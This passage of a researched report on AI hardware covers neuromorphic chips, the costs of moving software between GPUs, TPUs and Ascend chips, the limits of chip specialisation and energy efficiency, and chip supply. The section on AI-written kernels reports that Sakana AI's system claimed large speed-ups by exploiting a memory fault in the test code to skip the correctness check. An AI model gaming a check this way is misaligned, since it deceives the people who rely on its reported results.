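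Those values are realistic for some work. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a 43- to 47-fold drop in one H100's energy per token when going from one request to 64. The formula gives that result only if k is about 130 to 170 times m.

Other tests found much smaller gains. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that larger batches give a three- to fivefold saving, which levels off once the GPU is nearly fully used. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), which used a basic software setup with 32-bit numbers, the energy for each generation step stopped improving much at about four requests. Longer answers also use less energy per token, even without a batch, when the fixed energy includes reading the prompt, as it does in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), because they spread that energy over more tokens.

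Batching also makes users wait longer. *Exstill* (2026), which promotes its own chip, served a model with 1.7 billion weights on an Nvidia B300, with 16,000 tokens of text per user. Serving 16 users at once instead of one raised output from 1.0 to 2.9 tokens per joule, but each user waited three times as long for every token. k was only about 2.3 times m, probably because the model is small and each user needs a large cache. By the formula, even an unlimited batch would cut energy per token only 3.3-fold. A low-energy chip that can't batch therefore has a much better chance of competing with a GPU on this kind of work.

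In tests, GPUs gain more than neuromorphic chips from processing many requests or tokens together. SpiNNaker 2 takes ten times as long to process a batch of ten requests as it does to process one, while a GPU can process a larger batch in the same time, so *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* finds that GPUs tend to be more efficient with large batches. Abreu and colleagues ran the same model on Loihi 2 and an H100 GPU, and measured the energy each used to read a prompt, where all the tokens share the model's weights as in a batch. Loihi 2 used 3.7 millijoules per token at every prompt length. The H100 used 6.1 millijoules per token with a 500-token prompt but only 0.9 with a 16,000-token prompt, about a quarter of what Loihi 2 used.

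Sparsity can't fully rescue a spiking chip here. A chip can leave a row of weights in memory if no spike needs it, but the more tokens it processes together, the likelier it is that one of them will. Wu and colleagues give the share of rows that the chip must read as

1 − σ^(BT)

where σ is the chance that a given spike is absent, B is the number of tokens processed together and T is the number of time steps. With σ = 0.9 and eight time steps, one token needs 57% of the rows, but eight tokens together need 99.9%. The chip still saves arithmetic, but it reads almost as many weights as a dense one. The formula assumes that spikes occur independently, so the effect would be weaker if similar tokens activated the same rows.

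Companies that serve millions of people nearly always have enough requests to fill a batch, so a tenfold advantage measured with one user is weak evidence that a chip would lower their computing costs.

### Other ways that comparisons mislead

Tests often compare new chips with outdated hardware. The desktop GPU in the 2018 keyword test was a model from 2013. More recently, a memory chip from Peking University, published in 2026, is said to be 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, at reconstructing the surface of the brain. Nvidia's newer B200 has about seven times the A100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and four times its memory bandwidth. If the task sped up in proportion to either, the memory chip's minimum advantage would fall from 50-fold to between 7- and 12-fold. That would still be impressive, but it is a gain in speed on one specialised calculation. We can't infer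 from it how much energy the chip would save, or whether it could run a language model at all.

A chip can do well on a small task without having learned much. In 2020 Intel and Cornell University reported that Loihi could learn to recognise ten odours from a single example of each, even through heavy noise. Dennler and colleagues repeated parts of the study in 2024 and found that a hash table, a basic way of looking up stored data, did as well or better. The system also struggled to recognise a second recording of the same gas. The original test could not reveal this weakness because it used the same recordings for learning and testing, with noise added.

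Researchers can also understate power use by measuring too little of the system. In 2024 a group at Delft University of Technology flew a small drone with an event camera and a Loihi chip. The group reported that the network added only 7 to 12 milliwatts when it ran, but that the Loihi hardware drew 940 milliwatts while idle. Quoting only the first figure would understate the power roughly a hundredfold.

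Neuromorphic chips can be compared fairly with conventional hardware. *Benchmarking energy consumption and latency for neuromorphic computing* (2022) measured the power of the whole server, including its processors, and tried many batch sizes to find the one at which the GPU used the least energy per sample. A neuromorphic chip meant for a data centre should be compared with a GPU at that setting. A chip meant for a drone should be compared with a current low-power accelerator that handles one input at a time and runs well-tuned software.

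### Where the advantage is well supported

Neuromorphic chips do best where data arrives as a single stream, little happens most of the time and power is scarce. One example is Speck, a chip that combines an event camera with a spiking processor. Xu and colleagues cite figures of 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. At 0.7 milliwatts, a coin battery could power it for more than a month. Because the sensor and processor share a chip, these figures also cover more of the system than figures for a processor alone.

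Control is another strong case for neuromorphic chips. The Delft drone's vision network ran 200 times a second and let the drone hover, land and move sideways without outside help. Keyword spotting and sound processing have the same features, and their savings have been measured on several chips. The size of the advantage over the newest conventional low-power chips is less certain, because few studies include them. All of these networks are also tiny compared with a language model.

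### Training large models

None of the language models in these tests learned its weights on a neuromorphic chip. Zhu and colleagues' model and SpikingBrain were trained on GPUs. Xu and colleagues converted models that had already been trained, and Wu and colleagues converted one and tuned it further in a GPU simulation. NorthPole can't train models. Learning on Loihi itself has involved small tasks, such as recognising the ten odours.

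The most optimistic evidence about scale comes from a model rather than a chip. Zhu and colleagues found that their model without matrix multiplication improved faster with extra computation than a transformer did. They project that it would overtake the transformer at about 10²³ training operations, but their largest run used only about a sixtieth of that number. At that size, 2.7 billion weights, their model averaged 49.9% on the tests and the transformer averaged 50.7%. If the projection is right, a model that suits neuromorphic chips could match a transformer, but developers would still need GPUs to train it.

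Patel and Singh describe neuromorphic hardware as promising but "not yet production-ready at frontier scale". For training, even this description is too favorable, because no published test comes close enough to frontier scale to show whether the hardware would work there.

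## Whether AI software can move to a different chip

A new chip can affect AI progress only if people can run their models on it. Forecasters who convert better price-performance into months of progress assume that developers can use the cheaper computation. Moving software also matters to Hooker's argument about ideas, because researchers can test an unusual model fairly only on a chip that runs its operations at a reasonable speed. If software moved easily, a better chip would soon lower everyone's costs, and researchers could test each idea on whichever chip suited it. But if software hardly moved at all, Nvidia could keep its lead over better chips, and researchers would have no practical alternative for ideas that run badly on GPUs.

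Software moved to a different chip often runs but leaves part of the chip's performance unused. Suppose a chip offers 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of a GPU, but a developer's code reaches only 20% of that peak, compared with 40% on the GPU. The developer then gets 1.25 times the GPU's actual performance per dollar, rather than 2.5 times, and must also pay the engineers who moved the code.

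### The layers between a model and a chip

Researchers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations on tables of numbers. Below the framework, a compiler can combine several operations and translate them into instructions for a particular chip. Other operations go straight to a prewritten, tuned kernel. If the model is spread over many chips, a communication library moves results between them. Nvidia has spent almost 20 years building these lower layers around CUDA, its programming platform for GPUs, and a rival chipmaker needs its own version of each.

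PyTorch's argsort function shows what can happen to one operation when software moves to a different chip. The function takes a list of numbers and returns their positions in order of size. For the scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, sorted from highest to lowest, it returns 2, 1, 3. A mixture-of-experts model can use this ordering to choose which experts process a token.

When a program calls PyTorch's sort function on a GPU, PyTorch passes the call to a sorting kernel. On a TPU, the call goes through Google's XLA compiler, which requires it to be translated into a smaller set of operations. PyTorch has about 300 basic operations and XLA's input format has about 110, according to *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a conference talk by engineers from Meta and Google. The compiler then produces a program for the chip. Most of a TPU's arithmetic capacity is in its grid of multipliers, which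 helps little with sorting because sorting consists of comparing and moving numbers.

AI software can run far more slowly on a different chip. *The Grand Illusion*, a 2023 paper by Mince, Dinh and colleagues, reported that argsort, a sorting function, took 0.157 milliseconds on a GPU and 948 milliseconds on a TPU, about 6,000 times as long. The chip's design can't be the whole reason, because Adamax, a method of adjusting weights during training, was 5,700 times slower on the TPU even though it uses simple arithmetic that a TPU can do well. Some of the delay may have come from a step that happens only once, such as compiling the program. If that step took 947 of the 948 milliseconds, a thousand sorts would take about two seconds. If the whole delay recurred with each sort, they would take about 16 minutes.

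Moving software to a different chip can also fail at the other layers. XLA compiles a program for tables of a particular size, so a longer text can force it to compile again, which is awkward for a language model whose text grows with every token. Communication was a problem because the older software for running PyTorch on TPUs required every chip to run the same program, according to *TorchTPU*, a post on Google's developer blog (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026). PyTorch users often give one process a little extra work, such as keeping a log, and had to remove such differences by hand.

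### How much software failed to move in 2023

Mince, Hooker and colleagues tested the three main frameworks on two GPU models and two TPU models. For each framework, they took the 20 functions that appeared most often in a large collection of Python programs, and about 50 more at random from across the range of popularity. They ran the framework's own tests for each function wherever possible. A function failed partially if some of its tests failed, and completely if it didn't run at all.

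| Framework | Functions tested | Partial or complete failure on a GPU | Partial or complete failure on a TPU | Timed functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 65 | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 63 | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 63 | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Among the PyTorch functions the researchers could time on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Popular functions were no more reliable, and 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed at least partially. Wiley had promised in Google's *PyTorch / XLA now generally available on Cloud TPUs* that most standard PyTorch programs would run with minimal changes.

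The most common cause of failure was that nobody had written the operation for that chip. In other cases the chip didn't support a number format the software needed, or it stored numbers in fewer bits, which made the answers too imprecise to pass the test. Newer hardware didn't help much, as failure rates were almost the same on the A100 GPU as on the older T4.

JAX did well on the same TPUs because Google had built it to work with XLA. The barrier was therefore mostly between PyTorch and Google's software, and a researcher could get past it by rewriting a model in JAX. But rewriting takes time, and a researcher who only wants to test an idea may not think it worthwhile.

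The 44% figure counts functions, not PyTorch models, and includes functions that failed with only one number format. Only 17% of functions failed completely, but one missing function can stop a whole program. If a program used ten functions and each had an independent 17% chance of failing completely, the program would have only a 16% chance of running. The slowdowns are harder to interpret because the tests were much shorter than a training run, so any fixed delay made up a larger share of the measured time. The study covered only GPUs and TPUs, which both specialise in matrix multiplication, so it doesn't show how hard a move to a neuromorphic chip would be.

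### What has changed since

Google has since rebuilt the connection between PyTorch and its chips. The new software, TorchTPU, is meant to let a user switch a program from a GPU to a TPU by changing about three lines. Its developers tested it on 4,315 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and 2,968 (69%) ran. Only 289 (7%) failed because TorchTPU lacked an operation, and 14 missing operations caused all of those failures. Another 19 ran into bugs. The rest failed because of faults in their scripts, the test system or the models themselves.

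These numbers aren't comparable with the 2023 failure rates. The developers were testing their own product, they counted models instead of functions, and many models on Hugging Face are variations on a few designs. But if 14 operations stop 289 models from running, a fairly small amount of work could fix most of them.

AI software that can run on a different chip may not run fast there. In a talk, Van Greunen and colleagues give times for one training step of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, on one TPU. A step took 0.64 seconds when the software sent operations to the chip one at a time, and 0.047 seconds when it compiled the whole model first. The change in software alone made the step about 14 times faster. The talk gives no GPU times for comparison.

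Some models also include design choices that suit GPUs. Many developers fix the size of each attention head at 64 numbers, according to Basile and colleagues, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256. A matrix 64 columns wide leaves half of a 128-wide grid of multipliers idle. No compiler can fully fix this, because the head size is part of the model. A developer who wants full speed on a TPU must choose a different size before training.

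Portable kernel languages help when a researcher needs an operation that no chip company has written. The programmer describes the calculation on blocks of numbers, and a compiler works out the details for each chip. OpenAI's Triton works on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Google's Pallas is the main choice for TPUs, so a researcher may still have to write a kernel twice, once in each language. PyTorch's newer language, Helion, could remove that duplication, but in April 2026 its TPU version was still in development.

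Independent tests suggest that moving a popular model to a different chip is now routine but still takes work. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark runs open models on chips from four companies, with a separate script for every combination of chip, framework, model and number format. There are now too many combinations to test every night.

### Frontier models on several kinds of chip

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, which shows that a frontier model doesn't need Nvidia's chips. This is weaker evidence that software can move to a different chip, since Google developed its models, chips and compiler together.

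Anthropic is a better test of whether AI software can move between chips. In October 2025 it said it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and planned to expand to as many as a million TPUs. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on a mix of Trainium and Nvidia chips, according to data cited by Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. They also find public links between OpenAI and all three kinds of chip. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips trained which model, so we can't tell whether either has moved a whole frontier training run from one kind to another. The developers of over 40% of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face gave no indication of what hardware they had used.

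Running one model on several chips creates new kinds of error. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains why some of Claude's answers had become worse. One cause involved the operation that finds the most likely next tokens, which is closely related to argsort. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of this operation. A hidden fault in the XLA compiler made it return wrong results, but only for some batch sizes and model settings. Anthropic replaced it with an exact version, which is slightly slower. This kind of fault is harder to notice than a missing operation because the model keeps producing text.

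Even correct software gives slightly different results on different chips, because chips may add numbers in different orders, and the order affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. These differences can build up over a model's many layers. Ríos and colleagues cite tests in which the accuracy of one model, GLM-4.6, ranged from about 0% to 85% depending on which company served it. Rounding can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and they say the rest of each company's software also contributes.

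The largest developers can afford to move their software to a different chip. If a company spends $1 billion a year on GPUs and another chip does the same work for 20% less, switching saves $200 million a year. A move that cost $50 million would pay for itself in three months. A university group that spends $100,000 a year would save $20,000, which is less than one engineer's salary. The companies most able to move already have a successful type of model, while a researcher with an unusual idea usually has to stay on the common platform. Rival chips can therefore lower the cost of frontier AI without making it much easier to develop neglected ideas.

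### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems that write kernels could reduce that disadvantage. The work suits them fairly well, because a computer can time each kernel they write and check its output against that of a slow but correct version.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, had made an important matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. To speed up a whole model substantially, an AI system would have to improve many kernels or find one that was very inefficient. Kernels on a newly adopted chip are more likely to be that inefficient.

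Claims of much larger gains have often turned out to be wrong. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside users found that one of these kernels was slower, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the testing code to avoid the correctness check.

Benchmark tasks can also be faulty. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 250 programming tasks, and the best models produced a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's in under 20% of cases. The research organisation METR later removed flawed tasks, such as those whose output was almost the same whatever the input, and its own system achieved an average speed-up of about 1.8 times. These scores are out of date because AI models have since become much better at programming. But a high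 score still means little unless someone has checked that the kernel does the whole calculation.

Another problem is that AI models' training data contains little code for unusual chips. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models write kernels for Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips, and found that they did worse on platforms less common in their training data. AI-written kernels may therefore help Nvidia's established rivals, such as Google, before they help a start-up with a new design.

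### China as a forced move

Most developers can stay with Nvidia if moving their software is too much trouble. Chinese developers have less choice, because American export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy. If software were easy to move, many of them should already be training leading models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The public record shows only a few cases of developers training models on Chinese chips. Ríos and colleagues found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, whose own papers or model pages document training on Ascend chips. Baidu trained an older model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, on a mix of Ascend and Nvidia chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. The true number of cases could be higher,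 since some developers may not disclose their hardware.

DeepSeek has had mixed results moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. It trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025, in an article that Ríos and colleagues cite, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed several times and gone back to Nvidia's for training. According to later reports, it trained V4 on both companies' chips and serves it on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

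Inference moved to other chips first, which makes sense because a finished model needs fewer operations than one in training and usually runs on fewer chips. If a chip fails during inference, some users have to wait, but a fault during training can stop thousands of chips or spoil weeks of work.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, but will accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they can't get Western ones. Huawei's older chips apply one instruction to many numbers at once, while its 950 series can also run many separate threads, much as a GPU does. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests that the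 need to redesign software may be one reason customers have been slow to adopt the new systems. Huawei reports good results from training tests on the 950DT and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027.

Chip supply is also an obstacle to switching, and software may not be the main obstacle. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company can't make enough chips to satisfy Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. So Huawei already has more buyers willing to put up with the software than it can supply.

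The size of Chinese data centres reflects this shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia can use, and sales data to estimate which chips it contains. From these, they estimated that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site, which probably also uses Ascend chips, has the capacity of 123,000 H100s, or roughly 11% of Colossus 2.

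The 7% figure measures how many chips Huawei has installed, not how well software runs on them. In theory, Horinger is big enough for a very large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, so 81,000 H100-equivalents could finish it in about five weeks. If weaker software halved the speed, the run would take about ten weeks. That delay would be serious but not prohibitive, provided the chips could work together that long without failing.

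The Chinese case suggests that developers can switch chips when they have to, and that moving training takes years longer than moving inference. It tells us less about what a better chip could achieve, because Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's and switching to them would be painful even with perfect software.

### Moving to spiking or analogue chips

All of these moves keep the model the same. A GPU, a TPU and an Ascend chip can load the same weights and do the same matrix multiplications, so engineers can compare the outputs and fix any differences. Such moves are becoming easier.

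A spiking chip usually needs a different model. A neuron in an ordinary network might output the number 0.37. A spiking neuron could approximate it by firing in three of eight time steps, which gives 0.375, but with only four steps the nearest values it can represent are 0.25 and 0.5. More steps make the number more accurate but take more time and energy. The rounding errors pass through every layer, so researchers often have to retrain the network to recover its accuracy.

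Some operations have no simple equivalent in spikes. A transformer's attention compares each new word with a growing record of earlier ones, while a neuron on a chip such as Loihi mainly keeps a small running state. The language model that ran on Loihi 2 avoided this problem by keeping a fixed-size state. A compiler couldn't have converted a transformer this way, because the change required designing and training a new model.

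Analogue chips can still do a model's matrix multiplication, but each chip has its own flaws, so a developer may have to adjust the model for each one. NorthPole doesn't need this adjustment because its arithmetic is digital. It also doesn't use spikes, so it can run conventional networks once developers have adapted them to numbers with fewer bits.

Software is hardest to move to the chips that differ most from GPUs, which are also the most likely to change the kind of AI people build. Google could win over PyTorch users by supplying missing operations and a better compiler. A company that sells spiking chips would also have to persuade developers to replace models they have spent years improving, before anyone has shown that the replacements work as well at large scale.

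## How much improvement specialised chips have left

Developers will replace a working model only if the new chip is likely to stay ahead of GPUs, so the case for alternatives depends partly on how much further GPUs can improve. In a conference talk, Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, explained where their past gains came from. Bill Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist. He compared the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100 and found that peak inference performance had risen from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. He divided this roughly thousandfold gain into four factors:

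16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, instructions that do more work at once a factor of 12.5, manufacturing a factor of 2.5, and sparsity (skipping weights that are zero) a factor of 2.

Few users got the full thousandfold gain. The last factor applies only if developers have set half the weights to zero in a pattern the chip supports, and without it the gain is about 500-fold. Performance in any single number format also grew much more slowly. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, or about 22-fold in ten years.

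### Which gains can be repeated

A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of their length. Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore makes the circuit about 16 times smaller. Energy use falls by a similar factor in Dally's figures, from 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit whole-number multiplication to 0.2 for an 8-bit one. The Next Platform, reporting on the talk, credited number formats with only a fourfold gain, which is the reduction in the numbers' length rather than in the circuit's size.

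Going from 8 bits to 4 should give another fourfold gain, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support 4-bit arithmetic. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, where this source of improvement ends. Accuracy may set an earlier limit, because 4 bits can represent only 16 values. With whole numbers, rounding 1.5 to 1 or 2 gives an error of 33%. Dally shows that spacing the 16 values by equal ratios instead of equal steps cuts the largest error to 9%.

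Unusually large numbers cause more trouble. Patel and Singh report that developers can store weights in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, but that some of the signals between a large model's layers are about 100 times larger than the rest. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those are spaced evenly from 0 to 100, they are nearly 7 apart, and every signal near 1 is rounded to zero. To address this, Nvidia gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale. The language model that ran on Loihi 2 already limits most of its weights to 1, 0 and −1, so those weights can't be shortened much further.

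The gain from making each instruction do more work is nearly exhausted. By Dally's figures, a GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching an instruction and its inputs. A simple multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 2,000%. One instruction that multiplies small matrices does so much arithmetic that the overhead falls to 16%. A chip that removed this remaining overhead would save only about 14% of the operation's energy. This limits what language-model chips can gain by doing without instructions, although they can still save time and energy on memory.

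Sparsity could provide another doubling if chips skipped three of every four weights instead of two, but only for models that still worked well without those weights.

Dally attributes a 2.5-fold gain to manufacturing, which probably understates its contribution. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors running at 732 megahertz, while the H100 has 80 billion running at up to 1.83 gigahertz. That is 11 times as many transistors at 2.5 times the clock speed, so Dally's figure matches the rise in clock speed alone. The extra transistors probably account for part of his 12.5-fold gain from instructions, since circuits for matrix multiplication need space. The contributions of transistors and instructions can't be separated cleanly, because a GPU with simple instructions would have wasted much of that space on overhead. But further gains from instructions will depend heavily on better manufacturing.

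### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate good design from good transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate what a chip's size, transistors, clock speed and power should allow it to do. They then calculated

specialisation return = total improvement ÷ improvement expected from better transistors

Chips built only to mine Bitcoin improved 510-fold in performance per unit of area in a few years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for only the remaining factor of 1.7. Design had contributed much more earlier, when miners first switched from general-purpose processors to custom chips. Design also contributed little to gaming GPUs between two widely separated generations, accounting for a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6 while frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold.

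Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that there are a limited number of ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors. Designers can remove circuits the calculation doesn't need, run more of it in parallel, or build special circuits for particular steps. At the extreme, a chip could store every possible answer in a table, but a calculation with 100 input bits would need about 10³⁰ entries. Stable, widely used calculations are the best candidates for custom chips, but engineers also soon find nearly optimal designs for them.

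Neural networks were an exception to this pattern in 2019. On reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, the specialisation return for two image networks had risen up to sixfold in about four years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured. They assumed that transistors would stop improving at the 5-nanometre generation of manufacturing, and projected that performance on these networks would improve another 2.1- to 3.4-fold before then.

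That assumption was too pessimistic, as TSMC now makes 3- and 2-nanometre chips. AI chips also improved much more than the projection might suggest, although it was for FPGAs, so the two aren't directly comparable. Dally's figures show a 15-fold rise in peak 8-bit performance between a 2018 Nvidia GPU and the H100. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two, and the H100 has about four times as many transistors, which leaves a factor of about two for everything else.

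The step from the H100 to the GB300 fits the argument better. According to the rack specifications that Epoch AI used in its study of inference, a GB300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. An H100 does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so the gain is 7.5-fold. But a GB300 contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so the gain per piece is only 3.75-fold. Halving the length of the numbers should by itself give about a fourfold gain. Peak performance per piece of silicon therefore seems to have improved little for a fixed number format.

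The limit on gains from specialisation applies to a fixed calculation, but AI researchers keep changing the calculation. They have represented numbers with fewer bits and changed how models store and compare information, which gives chip designers new things to optimise. In their summary for SIGARCH, Fuchs and Wentzlaff note that each optimisation works only once. A new type of chip can give a large gain when it first appears, as Groq's did for speed per user, but it won't necessarily keep improving faster than GPUs.

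Results from an Nvidia test chip suggest how much known techniques might still improve efficiency. It reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule, while Dally gives about 9 trillion for the H100. But the test chip used 4-bit numbers, half of its inputs were zeros, and it occupied only 0.153 square millimetres. It also ran at its lowest voltage, where its clock speed was presumably near the bottom of its range of 152 to 1,760 megahertz. A chip running at a tenth of the speed needs ten times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time.

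### The physical limit for conventional chips

Low voltage saves so much energy because a chip has to charge and discharge its wires, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, used this relationship to estimate how efficient ordinary digital chips can become. They added up two costs for each 4-bit operation:

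energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost when a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch, which is assumed to equal the number of wires charged. C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length, and V is the voltage.

The lower limit for Q comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reliable switching takes roughly 10 to 100 times more energy. To estimate N, Ho and colleagues started with a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch each time, N is 30. Allowing generously for control circuits, N could be 3,000. They assumed that voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

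With values from the middle of each range, switching uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires use about the same. Ho and colleagues then drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate for the limit of 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. An H100 does 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, the H100 is about 200 times below the limit. The uncertainty is roughly fivefold in each direction, so the remaining gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold.

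At the rate reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), a 200-fold improvement takes about 16 years, which puts the limit in the late 2030s. The range from 40-fold to 1,000-fold corresponds to 11 to 21 years. The GB300, a newer chip, has at least as much room to improve. Rated at 1,400 watts, it does about 11 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, less than 1/400 of what the limit allows.

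The limit is also more than 100 times Olin-Ammentorp's highest estimate of the brain's synaptic operations per joule. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think conventional chips cannot match the brain's efficiency in arithmetic.

However, the estimate doesn't include the energy needed to read data from separate memory chips, which Ho and colleagues put at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 picojoules for a 4-bit weight. A chip at the limit could do nearly 100,000 operations with that much energy. Using shorter numbers doesn't solve this problem, because halving their length cuts the energy for multiplication to about a quarter but only halves the data to be moved. Chips that store weights close to where the arithmetic is done could therefore become more valuable as arithmetic becomes more efficient.

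The limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computation a dollar can buy, unless electricity gets cheaper. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3,000. If the chip became free but no more efficient, a dollar would buy only 11 times as much computation.

### Computing with light and noise

This limit does not apply to optical or thermodynamic computers, or to analogue, in-memory or reversible chips. Reversible chips recover the energy stored in their circuits instead of losing it as heat.

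An optical chip represents numbers with light. If a beam of strength 0.8 passes through a component that lets half of it through, the result is 0.4, and a detector can add several beams together. Light does not need to charge a wire, so optical chips could greatly reduce the energy used to move signals during a matrix multiplication. But the weights still come from electronic memory, and the chip has to convert numbers to light and back.

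In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described a working optical processor in *Nature*. It ran standard image and language networks almost as accurately as an electronic chip. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, which is less than an H100 achieves. In 2026 Patel and Singh still considered optical chips unready for frontier models. Optical links between chips are closer to wide use, but they would help GPUs as much as they would help rival chips.

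Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. Suppose a circuit pulls its voltage back towards zero with a strength of 4. Noise keeps pushing the voltage away, and the voltage's variance is proportional to 1/4, so measuring the variance gives the result of dividing 1 by 4. If many circuits are connected, their joint fluctuations give the inverse of a matrix. The circuits can also produce random samples directly, which some image generators need in large numbers.

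In 2025 researchers at the start-up Normal Computing reported a board of eight such circuits that could draw random samples and invert an eight-by-eight matrix. Another start-up, Extropic, calculated that its design could match a GPU on a simple image benchmark with about one ten-thousandth of the energy, based on a model of the hardware and not measurements of a complete system. Language models mostly multiply matrices and need little random sampling, so thermodynamic chips would probably require different models. They might change the kind of AI people build, but there is no evidence yet that they would bring frontier AI sooner.

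### What limited production in 2025 and 2026

Better chip designs make a difference only if factories can produce enough of the chips. A leading AI chip needs a processor made with advanced manufacturing, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two, such as TSMC's CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Packaging and memory therefore limited AI chip output that year.

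Memory replaced packaging as the tighter constraint during 2025. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output, according to Epoch AI. Their share then fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded, while memory became scarcer. Epoch AI also found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the memory shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

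Packaging had become scarce by July 2026, when TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported shortages of 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre manufacturing as well as CoWoS. Nvidia and Apple were taking most of the supply, and Amazon's chip unit was getting more 3-nanometre capacity. With a 12% share, AI companies had room to grow by outbidding phone makers and other customers, but three doublings would bring that share to about 96%.

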